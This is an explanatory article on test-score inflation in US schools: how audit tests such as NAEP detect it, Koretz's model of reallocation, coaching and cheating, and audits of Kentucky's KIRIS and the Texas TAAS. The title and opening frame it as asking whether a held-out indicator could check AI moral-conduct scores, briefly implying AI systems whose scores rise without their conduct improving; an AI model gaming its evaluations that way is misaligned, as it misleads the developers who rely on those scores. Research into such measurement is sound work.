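# Audit testing as a check on score inflation, and whether a held-out moral indicator could do the same for AI

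## What is score inflation, and what does an audit test measure?

Score inflation is the part of a rise in test scores that does not reflect a rise in learning. It appears mostly where scores carry consequences. A school whose results decide its public rating or its principal's job has reason to raise them by any method that works, including some that teach students very little. Researchers check for inflation by comparing the trend on the test that carries consequences with the trend on an audit test, a second test of similar content that carries none. In the United States, the audit test has most often been the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students. Developers of AI systems also train and choose their models by scores, some of them meant to capture moral conduct, so they too need a way to tell whether a better score means better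 conduct.

### A test is a small sample

Daniel Koretz, in *Measuring Up* (2008), explains the idea through an imaginary vocabulary test. A magazine publisher wants to hire interns with large vocabularies, but can't test every word an applicant might know. *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* (2008), by the education blogger Eduwonkette, cites Koretz's figure of about 11,000 root words for a typical high school student. So the publisher picks 40, avoiding words that everyone knows or nobody knows, because they would not separate one applicant from another. The 40 words matter mainly because an applicant who knows more of them probably knows more of the thousands not tested.

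In this example, the applicant's whole vocabulary is the domain, the full body of knowledge and skill that a test samples and about which its users want to draw conclusions. In a school subject, the domain might be eighth-grade mathematics. The test's developers write a blueprint that sets out how much will be algebra, how much geometry and so on, and then write a few dozen questions that sample from the domain, leaving most of the subject untested.

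Sampling of this kind does little harm in itself. If the publisher swapped one word for another of equal difficulty, some applicants would gain a point and others would lose one, but the average over a large group would stay the same. Testing specialists call this variation in individual scores measurement error. They use validity to mean how strongly a score supports a particular conclusion. A good statistics exam supports conclusions about a student's knowledge of statistics, but only weakly supports conclusions about their mathematics in general.

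Suppose someone obtains the 40 words and teaches them to every applicant before the test. An applicant who already knew 20 of them now scores 40 instead of 20, but their vocabulary has grown only from 11,000 words to 11,020, or less than 0.2 percent. Nearly all of the gain in the score is inflation. The test had no flaw and the applicant really did learn the words, but a score on those 40 words no longer indicates how many other words an applicant knows.

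Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, formalize this by treating a test as a collection of performance elements, a deliberately loose term for anything that affects either the score or the conclusion people draw from it. If the score ζ is some function f(π₁, π₂, …) of a student's performance on each element, the test weight of element i is the partial derivative ∂ζ/∂πᵢ, which measures how much the score changes when performance on that element changes slightly. Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the conclusion. Many elements matter a great deal to the conclusion but have a test weight of zero because no question covers them. Others, such as a knack for a certain question format, affect the score but have no bearing on the conclusion. Scores become inflated when performance improves on the elements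 with test weight but improves less on the rest of the domain.

Anyone who could write down the inference weights could, in principle, work out how much a gain was worth. Koretz and Béguin think the weights are too vague for that, so a second test is needed.

### Who gains or loses by a score

A high-stakes test brings rewards or penalties for schools, staff or students based on its results, while a low-stakes test brings few or none. The line between them is blurry. *Adapting to accountability* treats stakes as the pressure people feel, and notes that the first study to identify score inflation, published in 1991, took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced none of the formal sanctions that came later.

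In Education Week (2008), Koretz compared a test to a political poll. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a small sample, as long as nobody has a reason to try to sway the people in it. When the stakes of a test are low, students who do well on the tested part of a subject tend to do well on the rest, so a small sample is enough. When the stakes are high, teachers have a strong incentive to concentrate on the tested material and neglect the rest. For example, they can drop topics that never come up on the test or drill the format of the questions, and some educators have cheated.

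In the 1990s, some American states began to attach consequences to their own tests. Kentucky paid cash awards to schools whose results rose far enough. Texas rated its schools partly on pass rates and withheld diplomas from students who failed the exit exam. The No Child Left Behind Act became law in January 2002 and extended test-based consequences to every state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *K-12 Education*, states had to test reading and mathematics in each of grades 3 to 8 by the end of the 2005–06 school year, and to judge each year whether schools were making "adequate yearly progress".

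The No Child Left Behind Act aimed for every student to be proficient by 2014. According to the US Government Accountability Office report *No Child Left Behind Act* (2007), a school that received federal Title I money (aid for the education of poor children) faced corrective action after missing its targets for four years and had to restructure after six. By 2006–07, about 4,500 of the 54,000 Title I schools had missed their targets for four years or more. The federal law penalized schools and their staff but not students, though some states and districts added their own consequences for students.

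The Every Student Succeeds Act replaced that law in December 2015. It kept the yearly tests but dropped the 2014 deadline and the fixed sequence of penalties. States now design their own school ratings, but test results must still count heavily, and states must identify their lowest-performing Title I schools for improvement. The federal government has since relaxed its requirements further. *Ed. Dept. Has Now Granted 30 States Some Federal Funding Flexibility* (Klein, 2026) reported that by December 2026, 30 states could waive some federal funding requirements for their districts, the most ever. The consequences of a given score for a school therefore depend more on the state than they did before.

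Two well-known laws describe what happens to a measure under this sort of pressure. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, states that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law is broader because it covers damage to the teaching as well as to the score. Neither law settles whether schools should face consequences for results. Koretz and Béguin accept that an accountability system can do more good than harm even with some distortion, as long as someone can see how much distortion there is.

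### The National Assessment of Educational Progress

NAEP, also known as the Nation's Report Card, dates from 1969. The National Assessment Governing Board, an independent board of 26 members, sets its policy and decides what it covers. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, carries it out. Federal law requires reading and mathematics tests in grades 4 and 8 at least every two years, and less frequent ones in grade 12. NAEP also covers other subjects, including science, civics and US history.

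Only a sample of students takes the test. For each subject and grade, NCES selects around 100 public schools in a typical state and draws students at random from each, testing about 1,750. If fewer than 85 percent of the selected schools in a state participate, NCES does not publish that state's results. Students and their parents may refuse, but states that receive Title I money must take part in the reading and mathematics tests in grades 4 and 8, as must any sampled district that receives it. NAEP's own administrators give the test and spend a single day in each school.

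No student sees more than a fraction of the questions. NCES's *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design* describes how the developers sort questions into blocks and pair the blocks in overlapping combinations. One student might get blocks A and B, the next B and C, and another C and D. Each student answers questions in only one subject and finishes in about an hour and a half. Because the blocks overlap, statisticians can link the results and estimate how the whole group would have done on all the questions. The test can therefore include far more questions than any one student could answer, so NAEP samples the domain much more broadly than an ordinary test of the same length.

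The drawback is that NAEP, by its own account, produces no scores for individual students or schools. It reports results only for groups: the nation, the states, certain large school districts, and categories of student within them. The results are given as average scores on a numerical scale (0 to 500 for reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8) and as the share of students who reach the Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels.

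District results are important for audits because a state average can hide one city's results. They began in 2002 as the Trial Urban District Assessment, or TUDA. More than 20 districts now take part, and in most of them NCES tests roughly 875 students per subject and grade. In May 2026, the National Assessment Governing Board (2026) widened eligibility and renamed the program Trends in Urban Districts Assessment.

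Several legal rules keep the stakes low. The U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education* bars federal officials from using NAEP to rank or evaluate individual students or teachers, or to reward or punish students, teachers, schools or districts. It lets NCES withhold questions for ten years after their first use if it plans to reuse them, or longer if the long-term trend depends on them. It also makes unauthorized disclosure a crime. The ban on rewards and sanctions binds only federal officials, so governors and newspapers can use the results as they like.

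NAEP also changes over time. *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card* (Soldner and Muldoon, 2026) reports that about 600,000 students were due to take the 2026 round between January and March. It was the first round under new reading and mathematics frameworks, and the first in which most schools could use their own computers. Reading and mathematics results will not appear until early 2027, partly because NCES is checking whether the changes themselves affected scores. An audit depends on these checks, because a break in NAEP's trend would leave nothing to compare the state's trend with.

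### How an audit works

If students in a state have become better at eighth-grade mathematics, they should do better on any reasonable test of it, including one for which nobody prepared them. A researcher therefore compares the change in scores on the high-stakes test with the change on the audit test for the same grade, subject and period. If most of the gain on the high-stakes test does not appear on the audit test, that gain is suspect.

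The two tests use different scales, so a point on one may be worth more than a point on the other. To compare them, researchers divide each gain by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores are spread around the average. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), for instance, divides each two-year change by the SD in the first of the two years. Suppose that a state's average rises by 10 points on its own test, where the SD is 25, and by 3 points on NAEP, where the SD is 30. The gains are 0.4 SD and 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.4 SD would lift a student from the middle of the original ranking to about the 66th percentile, and a gain of 0.1 SD to about the 54th. A quarter of the gain on the state test also appears on NAEP, which leaves 0.3 SD to be explained.

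An audit compares changes in scores on the two tests, not pass rates, because each state sets its own standard for "proficient" and NAEP Proficient is a different standard. A state where 80 percent of students pass the state test and 35 percent reach NAEP Proficient may simply have an easier pass mark and no score inflation.

The share of the unexplained 0.3 SD that is inflation is debatable, and depends on how well the audit test meets four conditions.

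An audit test must cover a similar domain to the state test but sample it differently. State tests follow each state's own curriculum standards, while NAEP follows frameworks that its board draws up after wide consultation. If a state's schools made real progress in a topic that NAEP barely covers, little of the gain would show up in NAEP scores. But if the audit test were a near copy of the state test, with the same often-tested topics in the same formats, drilling would raise scores on both, and the audit would show the same inflated gain.

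NAEP's main attraction as an audit test is that nobody should be preparing students for it. Teachers gain little by drilling for a test that only some students take and that yields no score for their school. This lack of motive matters more than secrecy, since NAEP publishes some of its old questions.

Students must also try about as hard on the audit test as they did before. Those who know that a test has no consequences may not try hard, which lowers their scores. If their effort is equally low every time, the trend in scores is unaffected, so Koretz and Béguin regard motivation as less of a threat to comparisons over time than to comparisons at one moment. But a slow decline in effort on NAEP would look exactly like inflation on the state test.

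Finally, the same kinds of students have to take both tests each year. State tests reach around 95 to 99 percent of students, according to Reardon and colleagues, while NAEP tests only a sample. States and districts have also differed in how many students with disabilities or limited English they exclude, and those students score lower on average. If a district began to excuse more of them from the state test but not from NAEP, a gap would open between the two trends without any change in teaching. If it excused more of them from NAEP instead, NAEP scores would rise too, which could hide real inflation on the state test.

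## How can scores rise when learning does not?

Schools under pressure to raise scores can teach more or teach better, but they can also aim their teaching at the test, change who takes it or falsify the answers. E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardized achievement testing, warned in 1951 that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become the real goal of teaching, to the neglect of the broader goal behind it. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes the warning and points out that very little depended on test scores at the time.

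Koretz and his colleagues have classified the ways educators respond to high-stakes tests. Supporters of accountability hope that teachers will spend more time on instruction, work harder and find better methods. Koretz expects all three to produce real gains in achievement, at least up to a point, but the other responses are harder to judge.

### Reallocation and coaching

Reallocation means moving teaching time and other resources toward the content of the test. It can happen between subjects, as when a school moves two hours a week from social studies to mathematics. Its students may well know more mathematics as a result, and their mathematics scores still support conclusions about mathematics, so Koretz does not count this as a source of score inflation. The students may know less history, but an audit of the mathematics test can't detect that.

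Reallocation within a subject can produce real gains and inflation at once. Suppose a teacher notices that the state test never includes probability, and teaches linear equations in the weeks meant for it. The students get better at linear equations. The change may even be an improvement if probability matters little to the people who use the scores, but if it matters a good deal, the score now overstates what the students know about mathematics as a whole. Economists describe a similar problem in employment, where a worker with several duties neglects the ones that don't affect their pay.

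Koretz uses "coaching" to mean teaching that focuses on small details of a test that don't matter to the conclusion people draw from it. Some of these details, such as the format of the questions, have nothing to do with the subject. A student may find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by eliminating the wrong ones, without being able to solve the problem. Teachers can also coach students to the rules for marking written answers. "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't," according to a teacher cited by Koretz and Béguin.

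Other coaching teaches real content, but in pieces too small to matter by themselves. Questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, so a preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test advised students to memorize the common ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student who memorizes these can find the missing side of many triangles on the test, but may not know what to do when the two known sides are 4 and 7.

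If a question format is strange enough to confuse students who know the material, a little coaching on the format removes an unfair disadvantage. Koretz argues that coaching beyond that point generally inflates scores or wastes time.

Reallocation and coaching distort scores in different ways. After reallocation, the score on linear equations may be accurate, but it is a mistake to treat linear equations as representative of the rest of mathematics. After coaching, even the score on the Pythagorean theorem is too high. A researcher could expose the coaching by asking about the same theorem in an unfamiliar way, but would have to ask about neglected topics to expose the reallocation.

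Koretz finds ample evidence that teachers reallocate, sometimes by dropping untested content. There is less research on coaching because few studies have looked closely at the incidental details of particular tests, but several have found that teachers adapt their lessons to the test's question formats and scoring rules.

### Changing who counts, or what they answered

A school can also raise its average without changing its teaching. Suppose 100 students average 60, and the school finds a reason to excuse five whose average is 30. The remaining 95 then average about 61.6. No student has learned more, and each remaining score is as accurate as before. The gain is misleading because it compares two different groups of students.

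*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) lists a related practice, triage, among the unintended consequences of accountability. When a school's rating depends on its pass rate, teachers have reason to concentrate on students just below the pass mark and give less attention to those far above or below it. The students who get extra help may learn a great deal, but the pass rate can jump while the average student learns little more than before. A pass rate therefore exaggerates this kind of gain more than an average score does.

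Finally, educators can falsify answers, as some did in Atlanta, or give students the answers during the test. The resulting score gains are entirely inflation. Koretz separates cheating from reallocation and coaching because people can cheat on almost any test, however well it is designed.

### The arithmetic of inflation

A simple model shows how these responses combine. Divide the domain into skills and let gᵢ stand for the average student's gain in skill i. Let wᵢ be the importance of that skill in the domain, with all the weights adding up to 1. The domain gain is the weighted sum of the gains:

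D = Σ wᵢgᵢ

The high-stakes test has its own weights, tᵢ, which also add up to 1. Many of them may be zero. Coaching adds an amount c to the score and falsification adds an amount f, so the test gain is:

T = Σ tᵢgᵢ + c + f

Inflation is the difference between the two:

T − D = Σ (tᵢ − wᵢ)gᵢ + c + f

This is a special case of Koretz and Béguin's framework. When a score is a weighted sum, its sensitivity to a skill is the weight on that skill. The formula assumes that the same kinds of students take the test each time. If a school changes who takes it, the formula needs another term for the effect on the average.

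The first term in the inflation formula is the effect of reallocation. It is zero if students improve by the same amount in every skill, whatever weights the test uses. A test can therefore sample a subject unevenly for years without harm, provided that nobody adjusts their teaching to it. The term becomes large when gains are concentrated in skills that the test weights more heavily than the domain does.

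Suppose eighth-grade mathematics consists of five equally important skills, but the state test covers only linear equations and percentages, in equal parts, every year. The level of each skill is the percentage of all possible questions on it that the average student could answer. Nobody cheats, but over several years teachers shift time toward the two tested skills and coach students on the question formats. The coaching adds 2 points to the state test score. The table compares the total gain on the state test with the gains on three possible audit tests, on which the coaching has no effect.

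| | Gain in skill (points) | Weight in domain | Weight in state test | Weight in balanced audit | Weight in audit that favors untested skills | Weight in audit that resembles state test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | +12 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Percentages | +8 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Geometry | +2 | 20% | 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Statistics | 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
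| Probability | −2 | 20% | 0 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| **Gain from skills** | | 4.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| **Gain from coaching** | | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total gain** | | 4.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| **Gap between state test and audit** | | | | 8.0 | 10.2 | 4.8 |

The state test shows a gain of 12 points, but students have gained only 4 points in the domain. The other 8 points are inflation, 6 from reallocation and 2 from coaching. The inflation does not depend on the decline in probability. If geometry, statistics and probability had all stayed the same, the domain gain would still have been 4 points and the inflation 8. Scores become inflated whenever the tested skills improve faster than the rest, even if nothing gets worse.

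In practice a researcher sees only the total gains on the two tests. If A is the gain on the audit test, the gap between them is:

T − A = (T − D) + (D − A)

The gap therefore equals inflation only when the audit gain equals the domain gain. The balanced audit meets this condition, so its gap of 8 points equals the true inflation. The audit that favors untested skills misses some of the real progress in linear equations and percentages, so its gap of 10.2 points overstates the inflation. The audit that resembles the state test picks up much of the gain from reallocation, so its gap of 4.8 points understates it. If its questions also looked enough like the state's for half of the gain from coaching to carry over, the gap would shrink to 3.8 points, less than half of the true inflation.

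Inflation from falsification is easier for an audit to catch. Suppose principals had also changed enough answers to add 3 points to the state result. The test gain would be 15 points, of which 11 would be inflation. The changed answers would not affect any of the three audit tests, so every gap would widen by 3 points. However, an auditor could not tell from the gaps that cheating was the reason.

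Koretz reports, from research with colleagues, that the amount of score inflation varies systematically with the characteristics of students and schools. A ranking of schools by their gains can therefore reward the schools with the most inflation. If inflation added the same 8 points in every school, the ranking would be the same as without inflation.

### Why alignment does not prevent inflation

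States write content standards, which list what students should learn in each grade, and design their tests to match. Many educators believe that such a test can't mislead anyone, because if everything on it is worth learning, then teaching to the test is just good teaching.

In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) uses a hypothetical example to show how scores become inflated, and argues that alignment is not enough to protect against it. All 40 words on the publisher's vocabulary test belong to the vocabulary the publisher cares about, so the test is as well aligned as it could be. Yet applicants who learned the list in advance would do hardly any better than before on a second list of equal difficulty.

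Alignment ensures that what is on the test belongs in the domain, but inflation depends on what the test leaves out and whether teachers neglect it. In the five-skill example, linear equations and percentages would appear in any state's standards, yet the test was still misleading by 8 points. In an Education Week reply to the argument for alignment, Koretz notes that researchers found some of their most serious cases of inflation in Kentucky, where the test followed the state's standards.

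A serious objection to this, which an Education Week blog post attributes to a critic named Carey, is that lower scores on a national test may reflect a mismatch between the state's standards and the test's. If a state has decided that probability is unimportant, its schools have done nothing wrong by neglecting it, yet they score lower on NAEP for following their own curriculum.

In the model, this is a dispute about the domain weights. Suppose the state's officials give linear equations a weight of 40 percent, percentages 30 percent, and the other skills 10 percent each. Then the domain gain is 7.2 points instead of 4, and the inflation is 4.8 instead of 8. The amount of inflation differs, even though the students' answers are the same, because the people choosing the weights wanted to know different things.

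Koretz accepts that people who use scores can have different domains in mind, but doubts that a state's standards settle the matter. He asks readers to imagine an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. Before most states adopted the shared Common Core standards, the three had separate mathematics standards, but the employer would hardly have expected different mathematical skills from each group of applicants. The employer cares whether a new employee can use mathematics in whatever form it comes up at work.

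This seems right for employers, though it doesn't show that NAEP's weights are closer to an employer's than the state's are. The stronger reply to the objection is that a test does not cover even its own state's standards evenly, so inflation can occur under the state's own definition of the domain. In the example, 4.8 points of inflation remain after the officials have chosen the weights.

### How predictable are state tests?

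Teachers can't aim at questions they can't foresee. Koretz therefore argues in *Education Week* that a risk of score inflation needs only two conditions: the test must be a small sample of the domain, and important aspects of the test must be predictable. Every large-scale test meets the first condition. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz investigated the second in *The roots of score inflation* (2013), examining the mathematics tests that New York and Massachusetts gave in several grades from 2006 to 2008.

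A test's coverage can narrow at each stage of its construction, from writing the standards to choosing which standards to test, which content to use within each one and how to present it. For example, a standard might require students to understand the slope of a line. Questions could use words, equations or graphs, and the graphs could show lines that rise, fall or stay flat. If every question uses a graph of a rising line, a teacher can prepare students for that kind of graph and skip the rest.

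Holcombe and colleagues found substantial predictability at every stage. Over the three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered only 58 percent of the state's standards, while the Massachusetts eighth-grade test covered 90 percent. Points could also be spread unevenly among the standards a test covered. On the Massachusetts tenth-grade test, a single standard consistently accounted for 15 percent or more of the points.

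Koretz gives further examples from New York. One eighth-grade standard, on the angles formed when a line crosses two parallel lines, came up six times in the first four years of the testing program. Another, on understanding that numerical information can be represented in arithmetic, algebra or graphs, never came up. The state's curriculum document did not indicate that either standard mattered more.

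The questions within a standard could be just as repetitive. New York wanted eighth-graders to apply percentages to taxes, sale prices, interest and the like, and asked 12 questions on this in five years. Eleven of them gave a starting quantity and a percentage. Students had to multiply the two and sometimes add the result to the starting quantity or subtract it. The remaining question asked for a percentage change.

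Seventh-graders in New York had to compare numbers in scientific notation, and four of the five test questions on that standard asked them to pick the largest of four numbers. Given 4.1 × 10⁵, 9.8 × 10³, 2.7 × 10⁵ and 6.0 × 10⁴, a coached student looks for the biggest raised digit, finds two numbers with a 5, and chooses the one with the larger number in front. This works every time, and the student doesn't have to know what an exponent is. The state published all of its questions after using them once, so any teacher could find the pattern.

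These findings show that teachers had opportunities to inflate scores, but determining whether they used them requires data on how students answered. Koretz cites Jennings and Bearak (2014), who found larger gains on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier years. One would expect this pattern if teachers studied past tests and adjusted their lessons. It doesn't show how much of the gain was inflation, since a frequently tested standard may also be important, and students may have learned it properly. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, also used results on individual questions from Texas to explore why trends on the state test and NAEP differed.

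Scores seem to depend on how a question is presented as well as on its content. Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004) studied mathematics questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Koretz and Béguin report that people generally found a question easier when it closely resembled another in both style and content than when the two shared only the mathematics. The GRE is not a school accountability test, but the result suggests that practice on old questions can raise scores on new ones that look the same.

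Test developers have good reasons to reuse similar questions. Koretz notes that modifying a question that has worked before is cheaper and faster than writing a new one, and that surprises on a high-stakes test can provoke intense protests from teachers and parents. Similar questions also make scores easier to compare from year to year, because less of the difference comes from changes in the test. The Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium, a group of states that developed a shared test for the Common Core, gave its question writers templates for each learning target to make the questions more consistent from year to year. That consistency reduces random error in the trend, but it also gives teachers a better idea of what to drill.

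## What did audits find in Kentucky, Texas and other states?

In the 1990s, Kentucky and Texas both reported rapid gains on the tests they used to judge their schools. NAEP had begun publishing state results in 1990, so researchers could check those gains against a test that schools had little reason to prepare for. Much of the improvement did not appear on NAEP. Later studies of a wider group of states also found larger gains on state tests than on NAEP, though the gap was smaller.

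### Kentucky

The Kentucky Education Reform Act of 1990 changed how the state ran its schools and introduced a new test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). In October 1994, Education Week reported that in one year the fourth-grade KIRIS average across five subjects had risen from 26.4 to 33.2 points, and the twelfth-grade index from 27.9 to 38.4. Robert Sexton, who directed a citizens' group that monitored the reforms, found this encouraging but wanted to "look at the long run."

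RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of the improvement was real. KIRIS suited an audit well because its designers meant it to measure much the same skills as NAEP. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP, according to Koretz's account of the research in Cech (2008), *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB*. Koretz called the gains on the state test "bogus."

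NAEP scores also fell in other states. Education Week reported in 1999 that reading scores in most states dipped between 1992 and 1994 and recovered by 1998. Whatever lowered scores elsewhere may have hidden some real improvement in Kentucky, so it would be fairer to compare Kentucky's NAEP trend with other states' before comparing it with KIRIS. But the national dip would have to be about as large as the rise on KIRIS to explain the whole gap between the two tests.

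Kentucky's teachers were also skeptical of the gains. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) asked them how they had prepared students and why scores had gone up. Teachers described broad changes in their teaching as well as preparation aimed at the test. They attributed the early gains in their schools much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Teachers' opinions can't measure inflation, but they support the audit with evidence that doesn't depend on NAEP's choice of content or on how hard students tried on it.

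### Texas

Gains on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle." The state introduced the test in 1990 and fully implemented it in 1994, with reading and mathematics tests in grades 3 to 8 and grade 10. Most questions were multiple-choice, and teachers gave the test to their own students. The state published the questions after each round and wrote new ones, but the new ones closely resembled the old in format and content.

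*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared four-year gains on TAAS and NAEP. The cleanest comparison is in fourth-grade reading, where both tests had results for 1994 and 1998. On NAEP, white students gained 0.13 SD and students of color 0.15 SD, about the same as in the rest of the country. On TAAS, the gains ranged from 0.31 SD for white students to 0.49 SD for the group that improved most.

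NAEP tested mathematics in 1992 and 1996, so Klein and colleagues had to compare gains between those years with TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998. Texas fourth graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 SD on NAEP, depending on the group, well above the national gain. Their TAAS gains were much larger. In eighth grade, the NAEP gain was only slightly better than the national one, while TAAS scores again rose sharply. The two periods overlap by only two years, so the mathematics comparison is weaker than the one in reading.

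The researchers also compared fourth graders in one year with eighth graders four years later. This roughly follows the same generation of students, though not the same individuals, because NAEP draws a new sample each time. White students in Texas averaged 229 in fourth-grade mathematics in 1992 and 285 in eighth grade in 1996, an increase of 56 points, compared with 54 nationally. For Black students the increase was 50 points both in Texas and nationally, and for Hispanic students it was 47 in Texas and 49 nationally. In reading, the increase for each group was one point smaller in Texas than nationally.

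Texas officials were particularly proud of how much the gap between white students and students of color had narrowed on TAAS. On NAEP, the average white fourth grader in 1998 scored a full standard deviation above the average Black fourth grader in reading, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. The gap on TAAS was smaller to begin with and shrank substantially, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. Trends on the two tests diverged in the same way for Hispanic students.

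Erickson, Ho and colleagues (2007) point out in *Closing the Gap?* that two tests should show the same difference between groups if they measure the same thing. The disagreement in Texas could arise if schools with many poor students and students of color spent more time on narrow test preparation. Students at those schools would then gain the most on TAAS without catching up in reading or mathematics generally. Klein and colleagues consider this difference in preparation plausible, citing a survey in which teachers at low-performing Texas schools reported more frequent test preparation than teachers at higher-performing ones.

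Another possible reason is that TAAS was too easy for some students. A student who already answers nearly every question correctly can't score much higher. If more white students were near the top, the difference on TAAS would narrow even if both groups made equal progress. Klein and colleagues found some evidence of this ceiling, but it cannot explain why overall gains were so much larger on TAAS than on NAEP, because a ceiling would reduce gains on TAAS.

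Their suspicion of TAAS had begun with a smaller study. In spring 1997, about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools took TAAS and, a few weeks later, three other tests: a multiple-choice science test, a mathematics test with written answers, and a science test in which they carried out experiments. Schools that did well on one of these three tests generally did well on the other two, and the correlations between school averages were 0.71 to 0.88. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) But the correlations between school averages on TAAS and on the other tests were only −0.07 to 0.21. School averages on TAAS mathematics were almost unrelated to those on the other mathematics test, yet had a correlation of 0.85 with those on TAAS reading.

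When Klein and colleagues compared individual students instead of schools, TAAS scores correlated with scores on the other tests, at 0.42 to 0.53, so TAAS evidently measured something about each student's ability. But schools' rankings on TAAS did not match their rankings on the other tests, as one might expect if some schools had drilled for TAAS much harder than others. However, the 20 schools came from one part of the state, and the researchers had not chosen them to be representative and were reluctant to generalize. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* gives good reason for that caution. In the 20 schools, average TAAS scores bore little relation to the share of students poor enough for subsidized lunches, whereas across all Texas schools the two were strongly related, as usual. The statewide comparison with NAEP is therefore much better evidence.

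Klein and colleagues seriously questioned whether the TAAS gains extended beyond TAAS. They did not claim to know the cause, and they supported large-scale testing as a way to monitor students' progress. They recommended, among other things, that states periodically give outside tests to check their results.

### Two RAND reports on Texas

The report appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas, George W. Bush, was a candidate. It looked like a reversal, because David Grissmer and colleagues, also at RAND, had praised Texas's progress on NAEP in a study published earlier that year.

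The two teams mostly asked different questions. Grissmer and colleagues compared states' NAEP results after adjusting for students' backgrounds, and Texas did well in that comparison, which did not depend on TAAS. Klein and colleagues asked whether the gains on TAAS also appeared on NAEP. A state can improve faster than other states on NAEP while its own test exaggerates the improvement, and both happened in fourth-grade mathematics in Texas. Klein and colleagues discuss the earlier study in their preface and thank Grissmer for suggestions on the draft.

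The two research teams disagree about how unusual Texas's progress on NAEP was. Grissmer and colleagues used all seven NAEP tests given from 1990 to 1996. Klein and colleagues used a different selection, which included the 1998 reading results, and found that Texas had clearly outpaced the nation only in fourth-grade mathematics. Education Next criticizes Klein's team for ignoring student background. That is somewhat unfair, since they reported results separately by race and ethnicity, but they did not adjust for income or other family circumstances.

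Education Next dismisses both studies as analyses of small amounts of imperfect data. This is a reasonable criticism of any claim about where Texas ranked among the states, because different years or adjustments could change the ranking. It is a weaker criticism of the finding that TAAS gains were several times as large as NAEP gains. Against that finding, Education Next raises the familiar objection that a state test follows the state's own curriculum. Klein and colleagues anticipated this objection and asked how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country.

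### What made the Texas trends diverge?

The first part of Brian Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007) compares trends on state tests and NAEP in several states. It finds considerable inflation, even though the states' testing systems were quite different. On average, the state tests gained 0.08 SD more than NAEP every two years, according to a summary by reardon and colleagues, who count four states in the comparison.

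Jacob then used the individual questions on TAAS and NAEP to examine how much of the gap between gains on the two tests came from their different mix of questions. As a hypothetical example, suppose that fourth graders improved by 15 points on routine computation and by 3 points on everything else, and that computation made up 60 percent of the state test but 20 percent of NAEP. The state test would rise by 10.2 points (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 3) and NAEP by 5.4 (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 3). If NAEP actually rose by 5.4 points, the mix of questions would account for the whole gap, but if it rose by only 1 point, something else must have contributed too.

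Unlike TAAS, NAEP included questions that students had to answer in their own words, and it allowed or required calculators, rulers and other aids on some multiple-choice questions. Jacob found that these features could not explain why TAAS scores had improved so much faster. Differences in the skills tested and in question format did explain the faster improvement among fourth graders, but not among eighth graders.

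The fourth-grade result partly supports Education Next, because the content of the two tests mattered. But it does not rule out inflation on TAAS, since we would expect the same pattern if teachers had concentrated on the skills and formats that TAAS favored. Among eighth graders, Jacob's categories of skill and format did not fully explain the gap between TAAS and NAEP gains, so something else must have raised TAAS scores faster or held NAEP scores back.

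### State tests after No Child Left Behind

Researchers who audited single states may have chosen the worst cases. Such audits are also hard to arrange. At the forum Cech covered, Koretz said that state officials had often refused requests to study their testing programs. An audit that uses published results doesn't need the state's permission, and by 2005 every state had NAEP results to compare with its own test results.

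Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, took this approach with results from 2003 and 2005. This was difficult because many states published only the share of students who reached each performance level, and pass rates are a poor basis for an audit. Even on a single test, the size of the change depends on where the pass mark is. In Connecticut, for example, the share of fourth graders above each of NAEP's three reading levels fell between 2003 and 2005, by 1 percentage point at one level and 5 at another.

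Ho's solution was to use several pass marks at once to estimate how the whole distribution of scores had moved. Imagine drawing one student at random from 2003 and another from 2005. Let P be the probability that the 2005 student has the higher score. If nothing has changed, P is 50 percent. Ho converts it to a gain in SD units with the formula:

V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution, so it turns a probability into a number of SDs from the middle. For example, a P of 61.1 percent gives a V of about 0.40 SD. V is useful because it stays the same if a state stretches or compresses its score scale, as long as the students remain in the same order.

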